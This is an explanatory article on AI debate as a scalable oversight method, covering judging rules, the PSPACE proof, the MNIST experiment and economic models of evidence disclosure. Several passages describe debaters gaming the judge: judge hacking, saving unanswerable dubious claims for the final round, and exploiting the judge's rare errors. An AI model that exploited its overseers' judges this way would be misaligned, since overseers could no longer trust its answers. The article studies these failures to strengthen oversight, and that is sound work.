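# How a judge decides a finished AI debate, and when the verdict can be trusted

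## What it means to judge a debate after it has ended

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for their supervisors to check. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one won. During training, the developer rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so over many debates the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that the systems would win by telling the truth. Whether they do depends heavily on the judge, and on when and how the judge decides.

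### Why a supervisor would want a second AI

Developers train many AI systems on human judgements of their outputs. This works even for some tasks that people can't do themselves, because someone who could never make a robot do a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. It stops working when people can't tell good outputs from bad ones. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read the whole contract closely for one training label would be too expensive.

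The expert could at least find the mistake in a contract by reading all of it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a social science research project and hands in a paper with its code. Suppose the agent computed hundreds of statistics for different subpopulations and then wrote up the most surprising one. A reader of the finished paper may see nothing wrong, because the fault lies in what the agent did before it started writing.

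Scalable oversight is the search for ways a weaker supervisor can reliably supervise a stronger AI system. One such method is debate, which rewards a second AI for attacking the first one's answer. The supervisor then only has to judge whether the flaws the critic points out are real, rather than find them itself. Because an AI rewarded for attacking will attack good answers too, the first AI gets to reply, the critic gets to answer the reply, and so on. The method relies on the assumption, stated by Irving and colleagues, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

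### A debate about a holiday

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a judge who wants to know where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because of the weather. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) continues the same example to a verdict. The debater for Alaska can think of nothing more to say, and the human judge reads the transcript and decides that Bali wins.

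The judge in this story changed sides twice. If the judge had decided right after the remark about the passport, they would have confidently chosen the wrong debater. For this reason, Irving and colleagues let the debate continue even if the judge feels ready to decide. It ends when a debater resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind, or when the debaters have used all their statements.

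The judge also learned little about either place, since nobody compared beaches or hotel prices. The debate followed one line of dispute to a fact about passport offices that an ordinary person can assess, and the verdict on that fact settled the original question. Switching to Hawaii halfway through would not have helped Alice, because a debater who abandons an answer concedes that the opponent's objection to it was good.

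### When the judge speaks

The judge in the holiday debate judges after the fact, which means it takes no part in the debate and gives one verdict once the transcript is complete. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer only after the debaters have argued for a fixed number of rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this kind of judge mathematically, as a program V that takes the input (x, **a**, **b**) and outputs 1 or 0. Here x is the question, **a** is the list of everything Alice said and **b** is the list of everything Bob said. V runs after the last round, so nothing it computes can influence the debaters' arguments.

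Interactive judging lets the judge question the debaters during the debate. In the version Khan and colleagues describe, the judge may make a statement after each round, for instance to ask for a clarification or single out one part of the dispute, and everyone can see the statement in the transcript. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives the judge more power, since the judge also tells the debaters at every turn how probable each answer now seems and chooses when the debate ends.

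A judge who waits until the debate has ended cannot ask a follow-up question. If the person choosing a holiday wonders whether the expedited passport costs more than the flight, and neither debater mentioned it, the person has to guess. The judge may also combine two remarks from the transcript into an argument that neither debater made. The argument may be a bad one that a debater could perhaps have refuted in a sentence, but by then neither debater can respond. Interactive judging does not entirely remove this risk. Michael and colleagues describe judges who change their minds and immediately end the debate, so the debaters cannot answer the judges' latest reasoning.

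Judging a debate only after it ends also affects how the debaters argue. If they know that the third round is the last, they know that nobody will answer what they say in it, so a debater with a weak case has a reason to save a dubious claim for that round. Khan and colleagues have the debaters speak simultaneously, so neither alone gets the last word, though both closing speeches still go unanswered. Michael and colleagues prefer debates with no fixed length, so that each debater has to argue as if the opponent might get another turn.

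What the judge will reward matters at least as much as when. If the debaters know that the judge will rule against anyone caught in a lie, which Michael and colleagues give as the rule in the original proposal, then one exposed falsehood loses the debate, and a sensible debater makes only claims that will survive attack. (Michael and colleagues dropped the rule for their human debaters, who sometimes misread the source and said false things in good faith.) If the judge instead tends to believe whoever sounds more certain, the debaters will sound certain from their first sentence. A verdict that the debaters can foresee shapes every move they make. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the human in debate as a passive judge, which is a fair account of what the judge does while the debate runs but would be a misleading one of the judge's influence.

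Asking questions can inform a judge, but it also shows both debaters, including the dishonest one, where the judge is unsure. A transcript is also easier to reuse if no judge steered the debate with questions, since another judge would have asked different ones. Several judges can read the same transcript separately. A developer can show it both to a person and to a model that predicts the person's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggest, and see how often the two agree.

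Both arrangements can be compared to courts. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter announcement of the paper with the same title, likens the debaters to expert witnesses who argue before a jury. A judge who asks questions is a little closer to the inquisitorial courts that Michael and colleagues discuss, where a neutral magistrate runs the investigation. Michael and colleagues doubt that an AI could take over the magistrate's job, because someone would first have to train it to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is meant to solve.

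### Debates that end in a vote

Researchers also use "debate" for a different procedure. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) defines multi-agent debate, in which several language models first answer a question independently, then see one another's answers and update their own over some number of rounds. A majority vote over the final answers typically decides the output. No model has a side to defend, so adopting another model's answer is part of the procedure, whereas in a judged debate it would mean conceding.

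Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes two kinds of debate by their purpose. Models that discuss and revise are trying to improve their joint answer, whereas debate for oversight helps a judge assess answers that the judge may be unable to produce or verify alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, make the same distinction and call the oversight kind "judge-mediated" debate.

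In practice, the distinction is a bit less clear than these definitions suggest. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, covers systems that settle disagreements by averaging or consensus, and also some in which a designated judge weighs the arguments and writes a summary. So having a component called "judge" does not by itself make a system an oversight method. The more informative questions are whether the judge is weaker than the debaters, and so could be fooled by them, and whether it decides which side was right. Equally able models that pool their answers may well score better on a test, but a better score is little evidence of whether a weaker judge can catch a lie.

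### The vocabulary of the formal models

Formal work on debate borrows its terms from game theory and the theory of computation. A debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. If Bob's chance of winning the holiday debate rises from 50 to 60 per cent, Alice's falls from 50 to 40.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Alice and Bob are in equilibrium if both argue honestly and neither could win more often by bluffing while the other stayed honest. A dominant strategy meets a stricter condition, because it is a best choice whatever the opponent does. Honesty is dominant for Alice if no other strategy would win her more debates, whether Bob argues honestly, bluffs or talks nonsense. The difference matters because an equilibrium only guarantees that honesty is a best choice against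 an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, and a half-trained opponent may not.

Completeness and soundness describe what the rules of a debate make possible for an honest debater. Suppose Alice defends the claim "this contract contains no contradiction" and Bob attacks it. Completeness means that if the claim is true, Alice can win whatever Bob alleges. Soundness means that if the claim is false, Bob can make Alice lose whatever she replies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express these properties with two probabilities, c above one half and s below it. When the claim is true and Alice follows the honest strategy, the judge accepts it with probability at least c, whatever strategy Bob uses. When the claim is false and Bob follows the honest strategy, the judge accepts it with probability at most s, whatever strategy Alice uses. The gap between c and s can be small, because repeating the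 debate and taking the majority verdict widens it.

Neither property is much use alone. For example, a judge who accepts every claim has perfect completeness but no soundness. Both properties guarantee only that a winning honest strategy exists, and a real debater may fail to find it.

The human-judgement oracle is the formal stand-in for a person. An algorithm can ask it a simple question and get an answer, but cannot see how the answer was produced. If the judge asks "Does clause 14 contradict clause 3?", the oracle returns 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the debate has used one human ruling. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters may also consult the oracle, which represents their ability to predict what people would say. Only the judge's questions take up a real person's time, so only those need to be counted.

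Modelling the human as an oracle means that their answers define what is correct, so they cannot be wrong on the questions put to them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models a person who checks a single AI's claims and sometimes makes mistakes. Completeness and soundness then trade off, because each additional check gives the person another chance to expose a false claim but also another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

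In a consultancy, a single AI argues before a judge with no opponent. In the holiday example, Bob alone would argue for Bali, whether or not it was the right answer, while the judge questioned him. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the comparison condition for debate. Their consultant has a 50 per cent chance of having to defend the wrong answer, which makes consultancy a deliberately pessimistic model of ordinary training on human feedback. In the open consultancy that Elasky and colleagues use, the AI argues for its own answer.

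Consultancy usually includes questions from the judge, even when the debate it is compared with does not. Khan and colleagues, for instance, compare an interactive consultancy with a debate that the judge reads only at the end. Going from the consultancy to the debate adds an opponent and removes the judge's questions, so any difference in accuracy reflects both changes.

### Three meanings of a reliable verdict

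One kind of reliable verdict is right on each question. Li and colleagues aim for this with a worst-case guarantee for claims that Alice can break into smaller ones in a stable way, so that small errors about the parts would not overturn the whole. For each such claim, honesty is the best strategy and the honest debater wins with overwhelming probability. The remaining risk of error comes from chance within the debate. An honest debater can lose on other claims. For example, if Alice's only case for a true claim is that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single mistaken paper would reverse the majority, and the rules let Bob win by pointing that out.

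A guarantee that the judge is right on average is weaker, because it covers a whole population of questions and allows the judge to be wrong on a small fraction of them. A judge that gets 10 verdicts in 1,000 wrong has an excellent average, but it might get the same 10 questions wrong every time anyone asks them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argue that a bound on the share of errors could be enough in low-stakes settings, where a few bad answers can do only limited damage. It would not be enough where one bad answer could be a catastrophe. The average also depends on the mix of questions, so it can worsen without any change in the judge if users start asking harder ones.

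Finally, the verdict may have to stay right after the debaters have been trained to win. If an experimenter has two existing models debate and finds that the judge is usually right, the experiment has tested the judge only against those two models. Training rewards whatever wins, so if the judge has a weakness, such as trusting long answers, the debaters may learn to exploit it. Researchers call this judge hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on training with feedback from an AI judge, treats it as the default outcome with current methods unless the developers restrict the debaters in some way.

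Theory and experiment consider different debaters when they address this last kind of reliability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only when the debaters have converged in training on the judge's signal, while their own experiments, like those of Khan and colleagues, test debaters without such training. A proof of soundness holds against every possible opponent, however well trained, but only for the judge as the theory models it, whereas debaters train against the real judge.

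## The 2018 debate game and its polynomial-time judge

In the original theoretical argument for debate, the judge is a computer program. Irving and colleagues showed that a fast program judging two perfect debaters can settle far harder questions than it is known to be able to settle alone. They call this an analogy because they don't expect trained systems to play perfectly or people to judge like programs. The proof's details still matter because much of the later theory starts by changing one of its assumptions.

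### The rules

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge names a winner. Each debater maximizes its own probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum. After training, a user can skip the debate and use just the opening answers.

Irving and colleagues suggest instructing a human judge that "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Elsewhere in the paper, they add that refuting one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, even if the opponent made five others, because otherwise a short debate could not stand in for a large tree of arguments. They also say the judge should punish misleading statements that the other side exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. A debater may answer that the question is too hard,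 but has to defend that answer like any other.

People may find it unnatural to decide a debate on one refuted argument. If Bob makes a moving point and a weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may well still believe the moving one.

### Easy to answer, easy to check, and harder

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of "fast". An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n is not fast in this sense, because every extra symbol doubles the number of steps. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer.

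NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed group only requires looking up 44,850 pairs.

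PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For example, an algorithm can count the primes among all numbers of up to n binary digits by testing each number in turn and keeping a running total. This takes little memory, but the algorithm must test 2ⁿ numbers. Perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit is also in PSPACE.

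Every question in P is in NP. Every question in NP is also in PSPACE, because an algorithm with unlimited time can try every possible short proof, reusing the same memory for each. Theorists widely believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Fortnow's December 2026 post treats P versus NP as open. In late November, Anthropic had released a computer-checked proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. So debate's theoretical advantage over checking a single AI's answers depends on the conjecture that NP and PSPACE differ; if they were equal, an opponent would add nothing in principle.

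### Adding one statement at a time

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads some text and outputs 1 or 0. If H has to answer the question q alone, it can only handle questions in P.

In the next case, one AI, Alice, makes a statement x to H before H decides. She can win if H(q, x) = 1 for some x, written ∃x H(q, x). This is the definition of NP. Alice may be vastly more capable than H, but she can only use her ability to find statements that H can check. Irving and colleagues compare this case to ordinary reinforcement learning from human judgements.

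If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice needs an x that works against every reply, so the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for every". Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀, so longer debates can decide questions with more alternations between the two. A debate with a fixed number of statements can only decide questions in the polynomial hierarchy, which lies between NP and PSPACE. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every question in PSPACE.

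### A debate with three moves

Suppose Alice claims that there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ making (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃) true. Each variable is either true or false. Alice chooses the variables that follow "there is" and Bob chooses the one that follows "for every", so Alice sets x₁, then Bob sets x₂, then Alice sets x₃. The judge puts the three values into the formula, and Alice wins if it is true.

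| Alice: x₁ | Bob: x₂ | Alice: x₃ | x₁ or x₂ | not x₂ or x₃ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | Alice |
| true | true | false | true | false | Bob |
| true | false | true | true | true | Alice |
| true | false | false | true | true | Alice |
| false | true | true | true | true | Alice |
| false | true | false | true | false | Bob |
| false | false | true | false | true | Bob |
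| false | false | false | false | true | Bob |

Alice should open with x₁ = true, which makes the first bracket true whatever happens next. If Bob replies x₂ = true, she has to answer x₃ = true to make the second bracket true. If he replies x₂ = false, the second bracket is already true and either value of x₃ works. She can therefore always win, which is what it means for her claim to be true. If she opened with x₁ = false instead, Bob could win by replying x₂ = false.

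The judge checks only one row of this table, which doesn't show why x₁ = true was the right opening. One row is enough for a correct verdict only if both debaters play well. Bob wins four of the eight rows even though Alice's claim is true, so if the debaters picked their moves at random, the verdict would be wrong half the time.

A single AI could have convinced the judge in this example by giving it a complete plan: make x₁ true, then set x₃ to whatever Bob chose for x₂. If Bob had a hundred choices instead of one, a complete plan might need a reply to each of 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of moves, which is too many for any fast judge to read. In a debate, Bob picks the sequence he expects to hurt Alice most, and Alice only has to answer that one.

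### The proof

For any kind of question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which Alice, who argues for "yes", wins under optimal play exactly when the answer is yes. Irving and colleagues prove this theorem in two lines by citing the textbook result that every PSPACE question can be put in the alternating form above. The standard proof of that result can itself be presented as a debate.

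1. Take an algorithm M that answers the question using p bits of memory, where p is polynomial in the question's length. Call the complete state of M at one moment a snapshot. Arrange M so that whenever its answer is yes, it wipes its memory and stays forever in one particular "yes" snapshot.
2. There are at most 2ᵖ snapshots. If M takes 2ᵖ steps without reaching the "yes" snapshot, it has repeated a snapshot and will go round in circles for ever. So the answer is yes exactly when M is in the "yes" snapshot after 2ᵖ steps.
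3. Alice claims that it is, and states the snapshot halfway through. This splits her claim in two, one about each half of the run. Bob picks the half that he says is false, Alice states the snapshot in the middle of that half, and they carry on. After p rounds they are arguing about a single step of M.
4. The judge carries out that one step and sees whether Alice's two snapshots fit together. If they do, Alice wins.

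If the answer is yes, Alice can state the true snapshot every time. Both halves of her claim are then true, so she is defending a true claim whichever half Bob picks, down to the last step. If the answer is no, Alice's opening claim is false, and no midpoint can make both halves true, because the whole claim would then be true. Bob can therefore pick a false half every time, and the last step fails the judge's check. The debate takes about 2p statements of at most p bits each, which a polynomial-time judge can read.

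Debate with such a judge can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm can work out who wins under optimal play by exploring one line of the debate at a time and storing only the current line. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) starts from this exact match between debate and PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to the count of primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half, and if she gives the correct 15 for the numbers below 50, she must claim 11 for the rest, where there are only 10. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice can keep moving the extra prime into smaller ranges, but eventually she has to name it, and might say 91. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules for Bob, having only done some addition and tested one number. For numbers of 100 binary digits, the debate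 would take about 100 rounds, although nobody could test all 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice has to know what M's memory looks like after 2ᵖ⁻¹ steps, and Bob has to know which half of her claim is false. But a real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed protocols in which a debater with limited computing time can still win by defending the correct answer.

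The debaters must also play optimally. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will. They hope that debaters who are close to optimal will still try to be honest and only sometimes miss an argument, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also describe how training might cycle. Both debaters would learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, because there are none left to expose. One of them would then start lying again and win for a while.

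Finally, the judge must never get the last step wrong. In the prime debate, a judge who thinks that 91 is prime will accept 26 as the total. Even a rare mistake matters, because Alice decides where to put the extra prime and will put it where the judge is most likely to err. A judge who is wrong about one number in a thousand might therefore be fooled in every debate by a liar who knows which number it is.

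A human judge may have to decide a debate by checking a step of reasoning in unfamiliar terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims to have found the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute to whether "the free functor from sets to groups is unique" follows from three statements they both accept. Someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that it follows, and Alice can't switch to another line because she has already committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

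The halving argument also fails for random processes. If each step of a simulation includes some noise, Alice can choose noise that looks plausible at every step but adds up to an extremely unlikely result, so Bob has no false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question would solve this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real debaters could learn to play that version, and they leave the problem open.

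### The bet that lying is harder

None of this shows that honesty wins in debates between real systems. Irving and colleagues base that claim on a separate assumption, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The proof doesn't need this assumption, since a perfect Bob finds the false half every time. The assumption might hold for only some subjects when the debaters are imperfect and the judges are human, and they treat it as something to test.

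Irving and colleagues give an example of why it might be true. Two debaters can see a photograph of a cat, and a judge who can't see it has to decide whether it shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal one pixel. The honest debater says that a certain small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its center. The liar has to explain the green, and says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. But grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, where there is no green, so the liar needs another explanation. Each lie has to fit with everything around it, and the honest debater can choose which part to challenge. Irving and colleagues built a website for this game and found it "extremely difficult to lie" once players knew what they were doing. They only played informally, though, and report no win rates.

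The bet looks worse when the judge already believes the lie. People tend to judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion, and one short line of debate may not change their minds. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, or finding out which people judge well and giving them more weight.

### Guessing digits from a few pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue well in prose, so Irving and colleagues ran their one formal experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four.

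They then kept the judge unchanged and let two debaters, who could see the whole image, choose the pixels. The honest one argued for the real digit and the liar for a different one. The debaters took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each and could not misreport it. At the end, the debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. A search algorithm with full access to the judge picked each move after trying 10,000 possible continuations; the debaters themselves were not trained.

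The honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of images with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four. The liar had to name its digit before the first move, and the honest debater won an image only if it beat all nine wrong digits. In a version that was harder for the honest debater, the liar named nothing and won if the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

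The harder version is the fairer comparison with the judge working alone, because in both cases the judge picks from all ten digits. In that version, debate added 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. With four pixels, making the liar commit to one answer in advance added another 25.5 points, which was most of the total gain. This fits the theory, in which Alice's earlier claims bind her later ones.

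Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. A 5 could often pass for an 8. Irving and colleagues think their rules caused this. An honest debater could disprove an 8 by showing a black (zero) pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules only allowed debaters to show nonzero pixels. How hard a lie is to refute therefore depends partly on what evidence the rules allow.

The experiment supports the bet only in a narrow setting where nobody could forge the evidence. It did not test whether debaters would learn to be honest, because the experimenters assigned the roles. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports that Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier.

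### What a human judge should reward

In the proof, the judge's rule is part of a program, whereas a human judge gets an instruction in English. Abram Demski argued in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020) that rewarding "the most useful true thing" leaves too much open. A workable rule would have to make honesty the equilibrium and give useful feedback to debaters who are still far from it. People would also have to be willing to apply it, whether the debaters are good or bad.

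Demski tries several rules on a toy problem. The judge wants the sum of a long list of numbers but can only add two at a time. Good debaters would proceed as in the prime debate, with one claiming a total and splitting it into halves, and the other choosing a half to challenge.

The obvious rule, siding with whichever debater seems more likely to be right, works badly both early and late in training. Early on, the judge has no reason to believe either debater's figures, so a debater gains little by offering them. Catching one debater in a false sum is also weak evidence for the other, whose total may be wrong too. Late in training, the debater who answers first can take the correct answer, which leaves the other with a wrong one. A judge who knows this will trust the first debater and dismiss the second one's objections, so nothing keeps the first debater honest.

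School debating has a different convention, in which a claim stands unless someone refutes it. Demski quickly dismisses this convention because it rewards whoever gets the last word.

Under a third rule, which Demski draws from the holiday example, the first debater to say something recognizably false loses, and if neither does, the judge picks the likelier side. Suppose one debater says the total is 92 and refuses to elaborate, while the other says it is 91, made up of 50 and 41. The judge can't check any of these figures, so the debater who gave more detail has only given the opponent more to attack. In the proof, Alice can't refuse to elaborate because the game requires her to state a midpoint, but the English instruction doesn't require a debater to break a claim down.

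Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, replied that if there is time for more argument and nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume that the debater could have defended it in the time remaining. A debater who supports a claim then beats one who doesn't, unless the opponent challenges the support. If the opponent does, a shorter debate about the disputed sub-claim decides the whole debate. Christiano said that OpenAI's experimenters were using this last rule at the end of 2019, and pointed to a report on their work, which appears to be *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. In the toy problem, the bare 92 would lose to the 91 unless its defender disputed the 50 or the 41, which is how the debate is supposed to go.

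Christiano's rule seems to repair the incentive, but it requires the judge to assume something that is false early in training, as Christiano acknowledged. Untrained debaters leave plenty of bad claims unchallenged. Even at the end of training, an unchallenged claim shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from challenging it. Christiano said that how much a judge can infer from this is an open research question. Demski also suggested ending the debate at random, so that nobody can save an indefensible claim for the last round. Christiano answered that a judge with no time left should accept only what is self-evident and otherwise stay unsure.

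Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, preferred to keep the obvious rule and change the game. If the debaters argue assigned sides of a yes-or-no question, the judge can't guess who is right from who spoke first. Training the systems on human debates first would help with the weak feedback at the start. Demski agreed that assigned sides greatly reduce the problem. But one debater now has to defend a falsehood, so we can no longer hope that both learn to tell the truth, only that the judge identifies the debater who is defending the falsehood.

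Demski came to think that debate could meet all of these concerns if it were limited to arguments that a person can follow from beginning to end and that an AI merely finds faster. Christiano replied that he mostly cared about the more ambitious version. The PSPACE proof also describes that version, in which the full argument is far too large for the judge to read.

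## Judges who see only part of the evidence

The judge in the PSPACE argument needs to see only one line of the dispute, because the debaters' earlier claims bind their later ones. Many real disputes can't be narrowed down this way. Whether a drug is worth taking may depend on forty trials, and if each debater has time to describe only three, the verdict depends on which three they pick. Economists have studied judges in this position since the 1980s. In their models, the judge reasons correctly, and the debaters can leave out evidence but can't lie.

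### What silence tells a judge

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a judge who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition between the parties to bring out all the relevant facts, contrary to conventional wisdom. Suppose a seller has a car's inspection score, from 1 to 10, and can show it or hide it. A seller with a 10 will show it. A buyer who sees no score can then rule out a 10, so a seller with a 9 should show it too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down the scale until the buyer can infer that a hidden score is a 1.

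If a buyer draws no conclusion from a missing score, every seller with a poor score has a reason to withhold it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect a naive judge from such omissions, but can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom*, for adversarial litigation to lead even a naive judge to the truth, both parties must know the same things and have verifiable evidence of them, and one must want the decision that the judge would reach with full information. That party will then supply whatever the other leaves out. Two AI systems with the same information could meet these conditions, provided they have time to present everything.

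People seem to underestimate how unfavorable withheld information is likely to be, according to earlier research reported in *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019).

A party's silence should count more against its claim when the party is more likely to have evidence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties who have evidence only some of the time. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Alice has a test result, which is equally likely to be good or bad for her claim. A good result would make the claim 80 per cent likely to be true, and a bad one 20 per cent. She shows only good results, so she stays silent if she has no result (a 20 per cent chance) or a bad one (a 40 per cent chance). If she shows nothing, the odds are therefore two to one that she is hiding a bad result, and the judge should lower the probability of her claim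 from 50 per cent to 30 per cent. A naive judge, who ignores her silence, would leave it at 50 per cent.

Kartik and colleagues also found that a second party can make the judge worse off, even if the two parties want opposite things. This happens when disclosing evidence is burdensome. If Alice stays silent about a middling result, the judge will think worse of her claim than she does. But she expects Bob's evidence to move the judge, on average, towards what she believes, so his presence gives her less reason to disclose the result. If concealing evidence has a downside instead, such as the risk of being caught and punished, each party discloses more because of the other. This is a reason for judges to penalize omissions that come to light.

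### Five reports and time for two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask what rule a judge should follow when there isn't time for all the evidence. One of their illustrations has two television channels and five expert reports, one for each weekday, each naming the better channel that day. The judge wants the channel that won on most days. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. Both know all five reports, but they can quote only reports that favor their own side, and they can't misquote. The judge has time for two quotations in total. (With time for three, the judge could simply ask Alice for three favorable reports and rule for her if she produced them.)

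The five reports can fall in 32 ways, and Glazer and Rubinstein count the ways in which the judge gets it wrong.

If only Alice speaks, the judge could side with her whenever she quotes two favorable reports. This rule fails in all ten cases in which A won exactly two days. A better rule accepts only two days from Monday to Wednesday, or Thursday and Friday together. If A won three or more days, Alice always has such a pair. If A won only two, she has such a pair in four of the ten cases, and the judge wrongly sides with her. No rule gives fewer than four wrong verdicts with one speaker.

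If both debaters speak at once, the minimum is five. Under one rule that achieves this, the days form a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and Bob wins only if he quotes a day next to the one Alice quotes. In ten cases each debater has to guess what the other will choose, and the wrong side wins half the time.

The minimum falls to three if Bob answers after hearing Alice, under this rule:

| Alice quotes | Bob wins only if he quotes |
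|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

The verdict is wrong in three of the 32 cases. Alice wrongly wins if A won only Monday and Tuesday, because she quotes Monday and Bob can't answer with Tuesday. She also wrongly wins if A won only Wednesday and Thursday. She wrongly loses if A won only Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because Bob has an answer to whatever she quotes.

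The rule looks arbitrary. Whichever of Monday and Wednesday Alice quotes, Bob can't win by quoting the other, even though all the reports are equally informative. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in this setting has some pair of reports for which the favored day depends on the order in which they are quoted.

The reason is that a reply also shows what the speaker was unable to say. If Bob answers Monday with Wednesday, the judge can infer that Tuesday went to A, because Bob would have won by quoting it. A then has two days and B has one, so A has the majority unless B won both remaining days, and Alice is right with probability three quarters. If Bob answers with Thursday, Wednesday must have gone to A as well, and Alice is certainly right. If he answers with Tuesday, Alice presumably had no better opening, since she chose a day Bob could answer. A has the majority in only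 one of the five cases that fit this. A judge who works this out will therefore want to follow the table.

Some people seem to reason a little like this without being told to. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better reply to Tuesday's, and about 69 per cent chose Wednesday's. They also asked 38 students whether Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City would best answer evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok, if it had improved in all four. Half chose Manila, the closest to Bangkok. A debater who passes over the nearest reply seems to admit that it wasn't available. The samples are small, and Glazer and Rubinstein ask for more experiments.

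Nobody judges real debates by a table like the one above, and an earlier version of the paper, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), suggests this is because people state their rules in ordinary language. If a rule about the five cities can only distinguish the Far East from everywhere else, the best rule for a debate with a reply gives seven wrong verdicts, while a rule for one speaker, who must name two cities from the same group, still gives only four. So adding an opponent helps in this model only if the judge can apply a fairly complicated rule.

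### Finding out who has more evidence

A judge can also use an arbitrary rule to estimate how much evidence each side has but hasn't shown. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. One economist can point to 32 historical cases and the other to 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, but if the politician announces a preference for countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that qualify.

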